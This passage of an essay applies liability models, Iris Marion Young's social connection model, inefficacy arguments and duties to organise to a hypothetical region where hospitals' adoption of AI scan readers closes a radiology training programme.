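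Burnat and Davidson built a mathematical model of this problem. A vendor decides how open its AI system will be to inspection and how much to spend on preventing harm. A deployer, such as a hospital, then adopts the system and decides how closely to monitor it. The model treats the regulator as a set of fixed rules, including a minimum standard of openness and a penalty that depends on evidence of harm. The deployer's monitoring supplies part of that evidence.

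If the hospital finds evidence, it can recover some of its loss. Burnat and Davidson call the share it could recover if switching were free δ, and measure switching costs by an index, s. The share it can actually recover is

δ / (1 + s)

If δ is 0.6, a hospital that can switch freely recovers 60% of a loss it can prove. If s is 2, it recovers 0.6 ÷ 3 = 0.2, or 20%. This makes monitoring less worthwhile, so the hospital does less and finds less evidence. The vendor then faces a smaller risk of a penalty and spends less on preventing harm. It still meets the minimum standard of openness, so its paperwork looks as good as before. Burnat and Davidson call this *proxy compliance*.

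In the numerical example, δ is 1 and the probability of harm is 0.6 if the vendor does nothing to prevent it. The vendor's precautions reduce that probability to 0.37 when s is 9 and to 0.27 when s is 1. Adding strong independent audits reduces it to zero. The same equations give about 0.21 with no switching costs and 0.42 with complete lock-in. Lock-in can therefore double the probability of harm in this example, but removing it still leaves about a third of the original risk.

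These figures are illustrations, since Burnat and Davidson did not fit the model to data. The formula for recourse is also an assumption, as no law reduces a hospital's damages when its switching costs rise. But the assumption is reasonable as a description of bargaining, because a hospital that can't leave its vendor has little to threaten it with, and may hesitate to sue a company whose software it still needs. The hospital would do better to negotiate audit rights and compensation before it signs the contract, while it can still choose another vendor.

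Patients have no such reason to hesitate. Burnat and Davidson find that a penalty tied directly to harm, rather than to evidence the vendor can limit, makes the vendor more careful at any level of lock-in. They present this as a benchmark that the EU's new directive only approaches, because claimants must still prove a defect and a causal link. Even so, lock-in should weaken a patient's injury claim less than a hospital's complaint about its supplier.

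But the harm in the model is an error by the AI, and preventing such errors doesn't prevent dependence. The EU's directive is even meant to "encourage the roll-out and uptake of such new technologies, including AI", partly by assuring people that they will be compensated if a product injures them. Browne (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Ground Truth*, calls approaches based on fault vital, but argues that governments have given too little thought to how AI changes the structure of society. In the region, liability could push developers to build a scan reader that almost never makes a mistake. Patients would be safer while it worked, and the sixteenth hospital would probably stop hiring trainees sooner.

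## Responsibility through participation: Iris Marion Young's model

From 2003 until her death in 2006, Iris Marion Young worked on a second kind of responsibility to supplement liability. People have it because they take part in a process that harms others, whether or not they are to blame. She first called it political responsibility and later the *social connection model*. Her book about it, *Responsibility for Justice*, came out in 2011.

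### A tenant and a clothing order

Young (2003), in *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, imagines Sandy, a single mother of two whose landlord has sold her run-down building to a developer. Sandy works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall and spends more than three hours a day on buses, so she looks for an apartment closer to work. The area around the mall has mostly family houses, and its few apartments are too expensive. The wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. After two months she finds a one-bedroom apartment 45 minutes' drive away, and spends her savings on a down payment for a car. Then she learns that the new landlord wants a deposit of three months' rent, which she doesn't have. She and her children may end up homeless.

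Nobody has mistreated Sandy, and one letting agent even went out of his way to help her. A landlord who sells a building isn't expected to find homes for the tenants, and Himmelreich and Lim add in *AI and Structural Injustice* that Sandy's landlord may have sold because he couldn't afford the maintenance. But Young argues that Sandy's situation isn't bad luck either, since anyone who knew the housing market could have predicted that many people would end up like her. Well-paid professionals want to live in the city centre again, so investors pay developers to convert old buildings for them. Sandy contributes too by preferring the suburbs. Because so many others share her preference, good schools and shops open there while the city neighbourhoods she might have afforded decline.

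For Young, a social structure consists of the rules, expectations and physical surroundings left behind by earlier actions, and what people do in response to them. Sometimes the result goes against everyone's intentions, which the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre called a *counter-finality*. The closure of the region's training programme is an example. No hospital wanted it, but a student choosing a medical speciality a year later has to treat it as a fact, like the route of a motorway.

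Young's other main case is a real clothing supply chain, which *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2005) traces from the American retailer J.C. Penney to the Philippines. Penney had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. In this case it bought from a US importer, which sent the specifications to a Philippine exporter. The exporter hired a contractor, who divided the work among many small factories, and some of these passed sewing on to people working at home. Workers in factories of this kind are often girls of 13 or 14 who work 10 to 16 hours a day in busy seasons, and wages often come to less than 6% of the shop price.

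Young wants courts to punish managers who break labour laws. But factory owners can often truthfully say that a rival will get the order if they raise wages, and the government of a poor country can say much the same about losing foreign investment. The retailers with the most power over the arrangement, and the shoppers who benefit from it, never deal with the workers. Closing one bad factory achieves little, because others soon open elsewhere.

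For Young, *structural injustice* exists when people's combined actions within institutions put large categories of people under a systematic threat of domination, or of losing the means to develop and use their abilities. The same actions give other people the power to dominate or access to abundant resources. Individuals and organisations produce this injustice while pursuing their own goals within accepted rules.

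The closure may not meet this definition, even though it threatens patients' health and saves the hospitals $20 million a year. Garment workers and the people who buy the clothes are mostly different people, but the patients who risk a missed tumour may also pay lower charges because their hospital saves money. If the hospitals passed on all their savings, patients would get back half of the $40 million they lose. They would still be worse off, but it would be hard to name a group that gained at their expense, apart from the developers. Much dependence on AI similarly benefits and harms the same people. Someone who lets a chatbot make their decisions, for example, gains convenience but loses practice at making them.

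### How the model differs from liability

In Young's social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to the processes that produce an injustice shares a responsibility to help change those processes. Young describes five ways this responsibility differs from liability.

| | Liability | Social connection |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | Particular parties, which by implication clears the others | All who contribute, even when some are also guilty of crimes |
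| What is wrong | A departure from normal conditions | The normal conditions themselves |
| Emphasis in time | Mostly on a finished event | Mostly on a process that is still going on |
| How responsibility is divided | Each party answers for its own act | Each answers personally for a joint result, in which nobody can isolate the separate parts |
| How to meet it | By paying or accepting punishment | By joining others to change the process |

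Suppose the region wants to reopen its programme and assigns the task only to the 16 hospitals that caused the closure. Even if all of them start hiring again, they are nine short of the 25 the programme needs, so at least nine hospitals that did not cause the closure have to help. Under Young's model, it is fair to ask them because they too benefit from the arrangement and keep the programme shut by not hiring.

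The model also avoids the doubt about whether hospitals without a common board can be responsible as a group. Young borrows the philosopher Larry May's distinction between *shared* responsibility, which each member bears personally, and *collective* responsibility, which a company can have without any particular employee having it. The hospitals can therefore share responsibility before they form any organisation.

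In 2003 Young also stressed that this responsibility, unlike a duty to take a particular action, lets people choose how to bring about the result. One hospital might offer to teach trainees, and another might lobby the ministry. But the result matters, so a hospital that followed every rule may still have failed in its responsibility if it could feasibly have achieved more.

Young had a practical reason for leaving blame out of her model. People who feel accused tend to defend themselves or accuse someone else, and the region needs its hospitals to cooperate.

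### Deciding what to do

Young anticipated the complaint that her model makes nearly everyone responsible for nearly everything. She replied that people who can't work on every injustice should consider how serious each one is and what their own position allows them to do. In 2003 she suggested they think about connection, power, privilege and interest. By the time of a talk summarised in Carnegie Council's *Responsibility and Global Labor Justice* (2004), she had made connection the basis of the whole model and added collective ability to the list.

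*Power* is influence over the process. A health ministry would have the most in the region, followed by the developers, who could offer a discount to hospitals that keep their trainees. But power over lock-in changes as lock-in develops. While exactly 25 hospitals are hiring, each can save patients $40 million a year by continuing to hire, at a cost to itself of $0.5 million. Once the programme has closed, a hospital acting alone can achieve almost nothing. So any list of who has power soon goes out of date, especially when the programme is close to closing. Young adds that powerful people often like things as they are, so weaker people have to put pressure on them.

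*Privilege* gives people who benefit from an injustice a special responsibility, because they can adapt to change without serious hardship. Barry and Macdonald, in *How should we conceive of individual consumer responsibility to address labour injustices?*, object that those who benefit most may be least able to adapt. The factories with the worst conditions tend to supply the cheapest shops, whose customers often can't afford to buy elsewhere. A small rural hospital may need its $0.5 million to keep a ward open, while a rich city hospital could easily do without the money. If privilege means benefiting, the rural hospital should do more because it benefits more. But Young included privilege because some people can change without serious hardship, which suggests that the city hospital should do more. That seems fairer.

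*Interest* means having something to gain from change. Patients in the region stand to gain most, which raises the problem of asking victims to act. People's interests can also be hard to identify. Radiologists may want more colleagues to share the work, but a shortage could raise their pay.

*Collective ability* means being able to draw on an organisation that already exists. *Structural Responsibility* (Marin, 2024) recounts Young's example of the student campaign against sweatshops in the late 1990s and early 2000s. The students had little power over clothing companies, but they used their campus groups to win over universities, which had more. In the region, the programme's director can't make a hospital hire anyone, but has worked with all forty hospitals for years and can bring their managers together, as could a hospital association.

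These considerations may point to four different parties: the ministry for its power, the city hospital for its wealth, the patients for their interest and the director for having the right contacts. As Barry and Macdonald note, Young didn't think philosophy could supply a formula for weighing the considerations. Her list is more useful to someone who has already decided to do something than to forty hospitals arguing over who should pay.

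### When the people harmed share the responsibility

Young accepts that if responsibility comes from taking part, many victims of an injustice share it, but she argues that this does not mean blaming them. Garment workers have the strongest interest in better conditions and know things that outsiders don't. Schemes in which employers monitor their own factories without involving the workers often fail, and some make matters worse. Treating people only as victims would also deny that they can act for themselves. Workers may need help from abroad, particularly where employers punish them for organising, but Carnegie Council reports that Young wanted this help to take the form of solidarity.

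This is harder to accept when applied to the region's patients. Unlike garment workers, they may never learn that they have been harmed, and may be too ill to campaign if they do. Many people who will need radiologists in twenty years are children now, and some are not yet born.

Still, the responsibility can be very light for people with little power. A patients' group that asks every hospital once a year how many trainees it has would be doing a great deal, and it could act on behalf of children too. Excluding patients would probably be worse, because hospital boards and developers would then decide how much risk patients should bear. Radiologists are better placed to lead, since they can see the problem, but somebody should check whether they are protecting patients or their own pay.

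### Do people who do nothing get a free pass?

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to *Responsibility for Justice*, raised the best-known objection to Young's model. Suppose that people have a responsibility to change something and ignore it. A year later their neglect is in the past, and Young doesn't want to blame people for the past. So they escape blame, and the same thing happens each year they continue to do nothing.

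Barry and Macdonald make the same point by asking how, after twenty years of needless suffering, Young would judge people who could have acted but didn't. If she would not hold their inaction against them, people have less reason to act now. If she would, her model becomes much more like liability.

Suppose all forty hospitals in the region agree to restart the programme, and each promises to hire trainees again. Twenty-four keep their promise and sixteen don't. The programme stays shut because it is one hospital short, and the twenty-four have given up $12 million in a year for nothing. It would be absurd to say that all forty have the same responsibility as before.

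Nussbaum's suggested remedy is to blame people for failing to take up their responsibility in time, but not for their original part in the injustice. Young could accept this without giving up much of her model. A hospital that in good faith stopped hiring would still be blameless for the programme's closure, but it could be blamed for refusing to help reopen it. Young's book already allows us to criticise people who do nothing, and it is hard to see much difference between serious criticism and blame.

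But blame requires a standard, and Young lets people judge for themselves what they can reasonably do. A hospital that sent a junior manager to one meeting could say it had done its part. The sixteen hospitals, by contrast, are easy to blame because they broke a promise. Nussbaum's remedy therefore works best when hospitals have agreed who will do what, and by when.

### Is the contrast with liability real?

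Barry and Macdonald think Young made liability look weaker than it is. She held that an agent is liable only if the harm would not have happened, or would have been smaller, without that agent's act. In their counterexample, which is much like the poisoned lake case, ten people push a rock downhill onto a car when any five could have done it. All ten can be liable for the damage, and finding one liable doesn't clear the other nine.

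Young also thought it unfair to blame people for following accepted rules. Barry and Macdonald find this odd, because the inquiry is meant to find out what the rules ought to be. They also dispute her claim that blame hinders cooperation. Campaigners who blamed Nike for conditions in its suppliers' factories drew ordinary shoppers into the movement, and pressure on individual companies gave some of these companies a reason to join shared schemes such as the Fair Labor Association. Neither side has systematic evidence about the effects of blame, but the Nike campaign shows that blaming a company need not make everybody else feel innocent.

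Clothing companies long argued that they couldn't know what happened far down their supply chains. Campaigners answered that they should pay for systems to find out, and the term *due diligence* increasingly covers this. Barry and Macdonald also describe a proposal by the legal scholar Gunther Teubner to make each member of a network liable for failing to coordinate with the others. French law already imposes such a duty in parts of the health and social security sector. Under a similar law, each of the forty hospitals would have to tell the others before it stopped hiring trainees, and would be at fault if it didn't.

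That would be a very good law, and it undermines Young's claim that liability can't deal with structural injustice, but the region doesn't have it. Somebody has to notice the problem, persuade the hospitals and the public that it matters, and get the law passed, and nobody is liable for failing to do so. Under Young's model, people share responsibility for this work. Barry and Macdonald allow it some role, since they expect new forms of liability to develop slowly and think that solidarity may help in the meantime.

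Goodin and Barry depart further from Young in *Responsibility for Structural Injustice*. They reject her claims that responsibility for past injustice is individual and that responsibility for preventing future injustice is collective. They keep one of her less developed ideas, that people should take a stand against structural injustice even if it will probably be futile, and observe that many people hold this view.

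After the closure, a hospital board could take a stand by announcing that it would hire trainees again if 24 others did. The board would spend nothing unless the others agreed. If 25 boards made this announcement, they would learn that they could reopen the programme, so a stand that looks futile may not be. Hiring trainees alone would also be a stand, but an expensive one that might produce no radiologists. Goodin and Barry's principle is attractive mainly where protest requires little sacrifice or may encourage others.

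### Who counts as connected?

At the 2004 talk, someone asked Young why she spoke of social "connection" instead of social "relation". According to Carnegie Council, she preferred the more abstract word because structures connect people who may not want a relationship with each other.

The word "connection" is so abstract that it hardly distinguishes strong ties from weak ones. The sixteenth hospital to adopt AI is connected to the closure, and so is a patient who chose the cheapest hospital, a student who became a cardiologist, and a pension fund with shares in a chip maker. Barry and Macdonald complain that Young never explains what it means to contribute to an injustice. They add that finding where a structure begins and ends is about as hard as tracing the causes of a harm, the difficulty that led Young to look beyond liability.

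Her four considerations don't fill this gap, because they measure other things. The chip maker, for example, may have a lot of power but only a faint connection to the closure. A better test might be whose conduct would have to change for the injustice to end. For the programme to reopen, hospitals would have to change their hiring and students would have to apply, but the chip maker could carry on as before. This test is rough, but it ranks the hospitals well above the pension fund.

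Young's model also assigns no responsibility to people who have no connection to an injustice, even if they could easily help. A medical school in a neighbouring region, for example, might be able to train radiologists cheaply. It had nothing to do with the shortage, so on Young's model it shares no responsibility, but many people would think it ought to help. One could say instead that everybody has a duty to bring about justice wherever they can. Marin objects that such a duty binds every person with regard to every injustice, so it doesn't establish who should deal with which.

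### Acting from one's own position

Marin agrees that people share responsibility for structural injustice, but disagrees with Young about how they should act on it. Young wanted them to persuade one another in public and to work through governments and civil society, which anyone can do, whatever their position. Marin thinks this approach makes structures look like mere constraints that people have to escape before they can change anything. In Marin's view, structures also give people power and their actions meaning.

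Marin draws on the sociologist William Sewell, who described structures as made up of resources and the shared ideas that make them useful. People can apply an old idea in an unexpected setting. In the 1970s, for example, feminist campaigners demanded wages for housework, which people had regarded as an expression of love. The demand presented housework as work, which one can refuse. The campaigners could present it this way because they spoke as housewives. Marin likewise thinks the students who campaigned against sweatshops had influence partly because the public saw college students as respectable and knowledgeable.

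This makes the region's remaining radiologists look more powerful. They can sign petitions like everyone else, but they can also refuse to check the AI's readings unless a trainee sits beside them. The hospitals can't easily replace them, because so few radiologists are left. Lock-in therefore gives them more bargaining power until they retire.

A refusal would also delay some patients' scans, so the radiologists would need a good reason to think it would work. Marin stresses that others in the same position have to act too, and that the public helps decide what an action means. People might see the refusal as doctors defending patients or as a profession defending its jobs. Maeve McKeown's view that powerful agents bear more responsibility is a useful corrective here, because five radiologists may be able to disrupt a hospital, but only the hospital or a ministry can pay for trainees.

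### The model applied to AI

Himmelreich and Lim apply Young's ideas to an algorithm that American hospitals used to pick patients for extra care. It predicted medical costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were. The lower spending may reflect doctors' assumptions, the distance to clinics and patients' distrust of the medical system. By predicting costs accurately, the algorithm thus reproduced an injustice that many people had helped to create.

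Himmelreich and Lim argue that people and organisations may have a responsibility to correct such an injustice even if they are not to blame for it, much as you may have to pay for a laptop you accidentally spilled water on. They also ask whether AI has become part of what the philosopher John Rawls called the *basic structure* of society, the main institutions that distribute rights and advantages. If it has, people can demand that AI itself meet standards of justice, as they do with the tax system.

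Their example is still easier to fix than lock-in. A developer can make the algorithm predict illness instead of cost, but no improvement to the scan reader would keep the region's training programme open.

Jude Browne's 2025 book *Political Responsibility and Tech Governance* adds to Young's model by proposing public bodies, led by lay people, to consider how new technologies change the structure of society. Britain has something similar for fertility treatment, where the law bars doctors and embryo researchers from chairing the regulator. A lay body in the region might well have asked how many hospitals were still training radiologists, a question no individual hospital had a reason to ask. It would also give patients a way to take part without organising a campaign. But to keep the programme open, the body would also need the authority to demand hiring figures, and somebody with money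 would have to act on its advice.

Buddeberg combines Young's model with Apel's idea that people must discuss common problems and justify their conduct to those it affects. Buddeberg sees a close parallel between sweatshops and the working conditions of people who label data for AI companies, especially in East Africa and South-East Asia. But while most shoppers in rich countries could buy fewer clothes and still have what they need, AI has become almost impossible to avoid in many areas of life. A boycott of AI is therefore less practical, and people have to rely more on changing the rules.

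Changing the rules requires public debate, and Buddeberg points out that a few AI companies increasingly control the platforms where it takes place. Buddeberg still thinks people should resist injustice even when success is unlikely, partly because resistance keeps awareness of the injustice alive. In medicine, Buddeberg asks whether doctors will still feel able to contradict an AI's diagnosis, and how they will learn to judge for themselves. For the region, these questions are a good reason to involve the public before hospitals stop hiring trainees.

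Patients need each hospital to justify its own decision, but they also need a justification for the combined result, which no single hospital can give. Buddeberg would have everyone discuss that result together, but this doesn't settle who has to act if they disagree.

None of these three accounts settles when responsibility begins. When fifteen hospitals have adopted AI, the region is $7.5 million a year better off and no patient has lost anything. If responsibility comes from contributing to an injustice, nobody seems to have any yet, although this is when prevention is cheapest. Young's definition offers a way around this problem, because a systematic threat of deprivation is enough to count as an injustice. Patients are plausibly under such a threat when a sixteenth hospital is negotiating with a developer. This is much less clear when only three hospitals have adopted AI and nobody knows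 how many will follow.

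## When no single actor can prevent the outcome

A hospital in the region could accept Young's account of shared responsibility and still ask why it should keep hiring trainees if the programme will close anyway. Philosophers call this the *inefficacy problem*, in which an agent seems to have no reason to act differently if doing so would not change the collective outcome. Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, points out that the problem concerns reasons to act as well as blame. If driving to work changes nothing about the climate, it is hard to see why driving is wrong, or why anyone should take the subway instead.

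### Two versions of the excuse

A user of AI might argue as follows:

1. If I stop using AI, society will depend on it just as much as before.
2. I have a reason to stop, for society's sake, only if society would then depend on it less.
3. So I have no such reason.

A developer is more likely to point to a competitor:

1. If we stop selling more capable AI, a rival will sell it to the same customers.
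2. Those customers will then become just as dependent on AI, and about as soon.
3. We have a reason to stop, for society's sake, only if society would then depend on AI less.
4. So we have no such reason.

Developers often add that the rival would be less careful, which turns an excuse for carrying on into a reason to do so.

The user's argument leaves out the effect on the user. Someone who stops asking a chatbot to make every decision gets practice at making decisions, whatever the rest of society does. Many people therefore have a personal reason to rely on AI less. But this doesn't help the region's patients, who need forty hospitals to take account of a harm that falls on somebody else.

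### A small chance of a large harm

People who say their act makes no difference usually don't know that it doesn't. In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) develops this reply from ideas in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Kagan imagines a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25 and sends for another crate after every 25th sale. Most customers have no effect on the farm, but one in 25 causes it to raise and kill 25 more birds. A customer who doesn't know how many chickens the butcher has sold therefore causes, on average, the suffering of one chicken. If that suffering outweighs the pleasure of the meal, as Kagan assumes, the customer shouldn't buy the chicken.

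Suppose a hospital thinks that the number of other hospitals adopting AI is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 39. Its own adoption would close the training programme only if exactly 15 others adopt, which has a 1 in 40 chance. The expected harm from adopting is therefore a fortieth of $40 million, or $1 million a year, twice the $0.5 million the hospital would save. On Kagan's reasoning, it should keep hiring trainees.

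The table extends this to a hospital that knows how many others have already adopted and assigns equal probability to every final number that is still possible.

| Others that have already adopted | Chance that this hospital's choice decides the outcome | Expected harm per year | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 40 | $1 million | $0.5 million |
| 10 | 1 in 30 | $1.3 million | $0.5 million |
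| 15 | 1 in 25 | $1.6 million | $0.5 million |
| 30 | None | Nothing | $0.5 million |

So under this reply, only early adopters have an obligation. That is sensible advice about what to do next, because a hospital can't protect a programme that has already closed, but it is an odd account of who is responsible. It implies that a hospital that adopted first was wrong to take the risk, even if it would have done no harm had just fourteen others followed. It also implies that the last 24 adopters did nothing wrong, although they help to keep the programme shut.

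One could avoid this by dividing the total harm equally, so that each of the forty hospitals is responsible for $1 million. That equals the expected harm for a hospital that knows nothing about the others, but under equal division even the fortieth adopter would be responsible for it. Kagan rejects this kind of division with an example from Parfit, in which five people together save 25 lives when four would have been enough. If each gets credit for five lives, the fifth person could justify joining the other four instead of saving someone else who will otherwise die. That is plainly the wrong choice, since the other four would save all 25 without the fifth person's help.

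Kagan also imagines a light on the butcher's counter that turns yellow after the 24th sale, so the next customer knows that buying a chicken will trigger an order. The region's programme director could do much the same by publishing the number of hospitals still hiring. Fifteen hospitals could then adopt safely, and the rest would know that one more adoption would close the programme. Without the count, cautious hospitals would all hold back, and the region would lose the savings from those fifteen adoptions.

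But the calculation has the same weakness as Learned Hand's negligence test. If every hospital is certain that at least sixteen others will adopt, then under the calculation none of them is obliged to refrain, and the programme closes.

### Too lenient or too strict

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that this appeal to expected consequences fails. Nefsky describes how the objection applies to climate change: even if one person's drive pushes emissions over a dangerous threshold, billions of other people are also producing emissions, so the world would have crossed it an instant later anyway. Nefsky allows that a drive could still matter if emissions peaked exactly at a threshold, but the chance is tiny.

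The sixteenth hospital could likewise say that another would have stopped hiring the following week. In that case, its decision costs patients one week of the loss, about $770,000. If it gave up AI permanently to prevent this, after about eighteen months it would have lost more than it saved patients. But it can instead wait only as long as the others do, which costs it less than $10,000 a week. The objection is therefore weaker for a hospital that can see the threshold and change its mind than for a driver who can't.

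Nefsky's own objection is that the calculation gives implausible answers whether the expected harm is large or small. Ms. Lavish heats an indoor swimming pool, often flies away for the weekend, and drives her SUV along a scenic highway on Sundays for fun. Ms. Green lives in a tiny apartment, barely travels, and occasionally drives her grandmother's old Toyota to the woods to go hiking. One of Lavish's drives and one of Green's can produce the same emissions and give the same pleasure. If the expected harm is large enough to make Lavish's drive wrong, Green shouldn't drive to her hike either. If it is too small to make Green's trip wrong, Lavish does nothing wrong by driving every Sunday.

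The same is true of people who use AI. Suppose one person has a chatbot write every message and make every decision, while another asks it for help with a difficult letter once a month. A single request from either has the same tiny effect on how much society depends on AI, so we can't distinguish the two people by calculating the effect of one request at a time. Nefsky concludes that we need an *imperfect* duty, which leaves people some choice about when to fulfil it. A duty to give to charity is imperfect because it doesn't require anyone to answer every appeal.

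Nefsky's objection mostly doesn't apply to the region's hospitals, because each makes one large decision instead of thousands of small ones. The calculation can also account for each hospital's circumstances, such as a rural hospital's greater need for the money.

The hospitals have a threshold at 25, but users' dependence on chatbots may grow so gradually that no single request makes a noticeable difference. Kagan discusses a torture machine with a thousand switches, each of which increases the current too little for the victim to feel. He accepts that the expected harm of flipping a switch would be zero if no switch ever made the pain worse, but argues that at least one switch must do so. Nefsky disputed this in a 2011 reply. If Nefsky is right, users need a reason that doesn't depend on their chance of making a difference.

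### Taking part without making a difference

Christopher Kutz argued in *Complicity* (2000) that people can be accountable for a wrong because they intend to take part in it, even if their part changes nothing. His central case is the 1945 bombing of Dresden, which involved so many aircraft that no single crew changed the result. Aragon and Jaggar write in *Agency, complicity, and the responsibility to resist structural injustice* (2018) that Kutz would hold a crew complicit even if its bomb failed to go off.

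This fits some of the people involved in AI. An engineer at an AI company may be right that the company would hire someone else to write the same code, but is still taking part in the company's project. If twenty hospitals had formed a purchasing group and agreed to end their traineeships together, all twenty would be complicit in that decision, including the four that weren't needed for the closure.

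But the region's hospitals decided separately, without a common plan, and none meant to contribute to closing the programme. Young rejected Kutz's account because most people who contribute to structural injustice likewise do not intend to take part in anything unjust.

Aragon and Jaggar keep the idea of complicity but drop the requirement that it be intentional. They call people *structurally complicit* when their actions reinforce unjust structures in which they participate. Their example is the employment of migrant domestic workers, of whom there were more than 11 million in 2013. Many work alone in private homes, and some countries tie their right to stay to one employer. A family that pays its housekeeper well and gives her flexible hours still leaves her and millions of others just as vulnerable to a worse employer.

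Declining to take part doesn't help much either. A hospital that refused to buy AI after the closure would not contribute to the region's reliance on it, but the programme would still be shut. Aragon and Jaggar want people to work with others to change the practice. They don't blame everyone who takes part, but they think taking part leaves people morally tainted.

Aragon and Jaggar's account of complicity applies even to the hospitals that Kagan's calculation excuses. The thirtieth hospital to stop hiring makes it more normal to run a hospital without trainees, even though the programme has already closed. Aragon and Jaggar also say Young never showed why a connection to injustice creates a responsibility, and they think complicity explains it.

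But the word "reinforce" brings back the inefficacy problem. If the thirtieth hospital's decision makes other hospitals a little less likely to hire again, it makes a difference, and we still have to estimate how much. If it has no such effect, it isn't clear what it reinforces. Aragon and Jaggar write that injustice couldn't happen without complicity, which is true of everyone's complicity together but not of one hospital's. Their account also applies only if the closure is an injustice, and it may be a serious harm without being one.

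In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Nefsky argues that an act can matter as a means to an outcome without making a difference to it. Suppose the programme needs 25 hospitals to start hiring again before it can reopen, and thirty do. No single hospital was necessary, since the other 29 would have been enough, but it would be strange to say that none of them helped. Nefsky has argued elsewhere that an act can help in this way as long as there is a chance that too few people will act for the outcome to happen.

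This is promising because it explains why people have a reason to join in even when others may do enough without them. It also shows when they have no such reason. For example, a hospital that hires trainees does nothing to reopen the programme if no other hospital is considering hiring them. To know whether hiring trainees would help, a hospital has to find out what the others are prepared to do.

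### A duty to organise

In *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* (1970), the philosopher Virginia Held asked when we can blame strangers for something that none of them could have done alone. In one of her examples, passengers in a subway car watch a man attack another passenger. Together they could easily stop him, and any reasonable person can see that they should. Held thinks they are to blame if they do nothing, even though they have never met.

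Held's other example is closer to the region's problem. Three passers-by find a man trapped under a collapsed building, but they can't agree how to move the beams, and he dies. We can't fairly blame them for failing to use a particular method, because it wasn't clear which was best. But they obviously had to do something, so Held would blame them for failing to organise themselves well enough to decide.

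Suppose that in the region without a health ministry, the programme's director warns all forty hospitals when only 26 are still hiring. Obviously 25 of them have to keep hiring, but it isn't obvious which 25, or whether the others should compensate them. By Held's standard, the hospitals may not be to blame for failing to adopt a particular plan, but they are to blame if they ignore the warning and never meet.

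The philosopher Stephanie Collins turned this idea into a theory of *duties to organise*, which she calls collectivisation duties. In *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (2013), she argues that only agents can have duties, and that a group is an agent only if it has a way of making decisions as a group. A company has a board and a state has a government, so both can have duties of their own. The world's AI users have no such way of making decisions, so they cannot have a collective duty to keep reliance on AI reversible.

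A duty requires the ability to fulfil it, and no single user can keep a whole society's reliance on AI reversible. Collins argues that individuals can still have a duty to take steps towards forming a group that could act. Once the group exists, the duty to solve the problem belongs to the group.

Some philosophers, including Bill Wringe and Anne Schwenkenbecher, think that even unorganised people can have duties together. This has limited practical importance, because people who share such a duty would usually have to begin by organising themselves. Collins's account is more useful for working out who should do what. On that account, each hospital is an agent, as are the two developers and the regulator. The forty hospitals together become an agent only when they set up an association or committee that can make decisions for them.

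An agreement that kept 25 hospitals hiring for one year would be worth $27.5 million to the region, because it would turn a loss of $20 million into a gain of $7.5 million. If each of the 40 hospitals spent $20,000 of staff time on negotiating it, the attempt would cost $0.8 million and would be worthwhile even with a 3% chance of success.

Nefsky notes that the inefficacy problem can apply to organising as well, because a government will rarely change its decision over one more signature or one more protester. This is a serious difficulty for the users of a chatbot with hundreds of millions of customers, but much less so for forty hospitals whose managers could fit into one room. One hospital can change the outcome by calling a meeting that nobody else has called.

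Each hospital could still wait for another to begin. But if two hospitals send out invitations, they waste an afternoon at most, whereas if none does, the programme closes. So every hospital that has heard the warning should be ready to call the meeting itself, unless it knows that someone else is doing so. If some hospitals refuse to take part, the question is how to divide the work.

Small groups with known members therefore have the strongest duties to organise. A single user can fulfil such a duty by joining an existing patients' association or union. Few users could found an effective organisation, and those with little time or money may have no duty beyond offering their support.

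### "If we stop, a rival will do it"

The developer's excuse, that a rival would sell the product anyway, is an old one. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who hears from an older colleague about a job researching chemical and biological weapons. George opposes this research, but if he turns the job down, it will go to someone who will pursue the work more enthusiastically. Williams thought that George's own convictions could matter, and that comparing the results alone can't settle what he should do. Selling a scan reader is different because it does a lot of good and a developer could sincerely believe in it. The developer's excuse therefore depends on whether the rival would really have the same effect.

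Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon put Claude to "all lawful uses" provides some evidence. Rivals took over the work, so the excuse would have been largely correct about the final result. But the handover took about seven months, and the dispute brought the limits on military AI before courts and the public. A rival is rarely a perfect and immediate substitute. If one of the region's developers withdrew just before the sixteenth sale and the other needed six months to supply its customers, patients would be spared $20 million.

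The claim that a rival would be less careful also deserves some suspicion, because each developer can say it about the other and they can't both be right. A careful developer may also encourage less careful ones by proving that there is a market or by making them hurry.

Even when the excuse is sound, it covers only measures that would drive customers away. A developer can tell the programme's director how many of its customers have stopped taking trainees without losing business to a rival that tells the director nothing. The same is probably true of publishing tests that show what happens to doctors' skills.

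Other measures require cooperation. Suppose each developer has twenty customers, and one developer requires its customers to keep hiring trainees. Even if all twenty stayed, the programme would be five hospitals short. They probably wouldn't stay, because the rival's contract would save them $0.5 million a year. The developer would lose its business and the programme would close anyway.

But a developer that can't safely act alone can still make a conditional commitment, by promising to put the requirement in its contracts from the day its rival does the same. The developer loses nothing if the rival refuses, and the programme survives if the rival agrees and both enforce their contracts. A developer that says it would act if its rival did seems to have no good reason not to say so publicly.

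A conditional commitment means little if the others will never meet the condition, or if nobody can check whether they have. For example, a company commits to almost nothing by promising to act once every developer in the world agrees. In the region, a company making a serious promise would name the one rival that matters and the clause both contracts need.

Agreements between competitors can also break antitrust law. In September 2026, plaintiffs alleged that four developers had done this by coordinating a slowdown. A binding rule that applies to everyone avoids this danger and removes the advantage a developer could gain by abandoning an agreement. A developer that continues only because its rivals would continue without it has a strong reason to support such a rule. If it lobbies against the rule, it undermines its own excuse, because it is helping to preserve the competition that it says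 leaves it no choice. It might still object in good faith to a badly drafted rule. Supporting regulation doesn't prove good faith, since an established company may welcome rules that its smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

The French article *« Pour le bien de l'humanité »* recounts that in September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for worldwide AI regulation at the United Nations Security Council. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the Council that badly managed AI could endanger all of humanity. Such a speech takes little effort, but when governments propose an actual rule, they can hold the companies to what their leaders said.

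### The Paris Call

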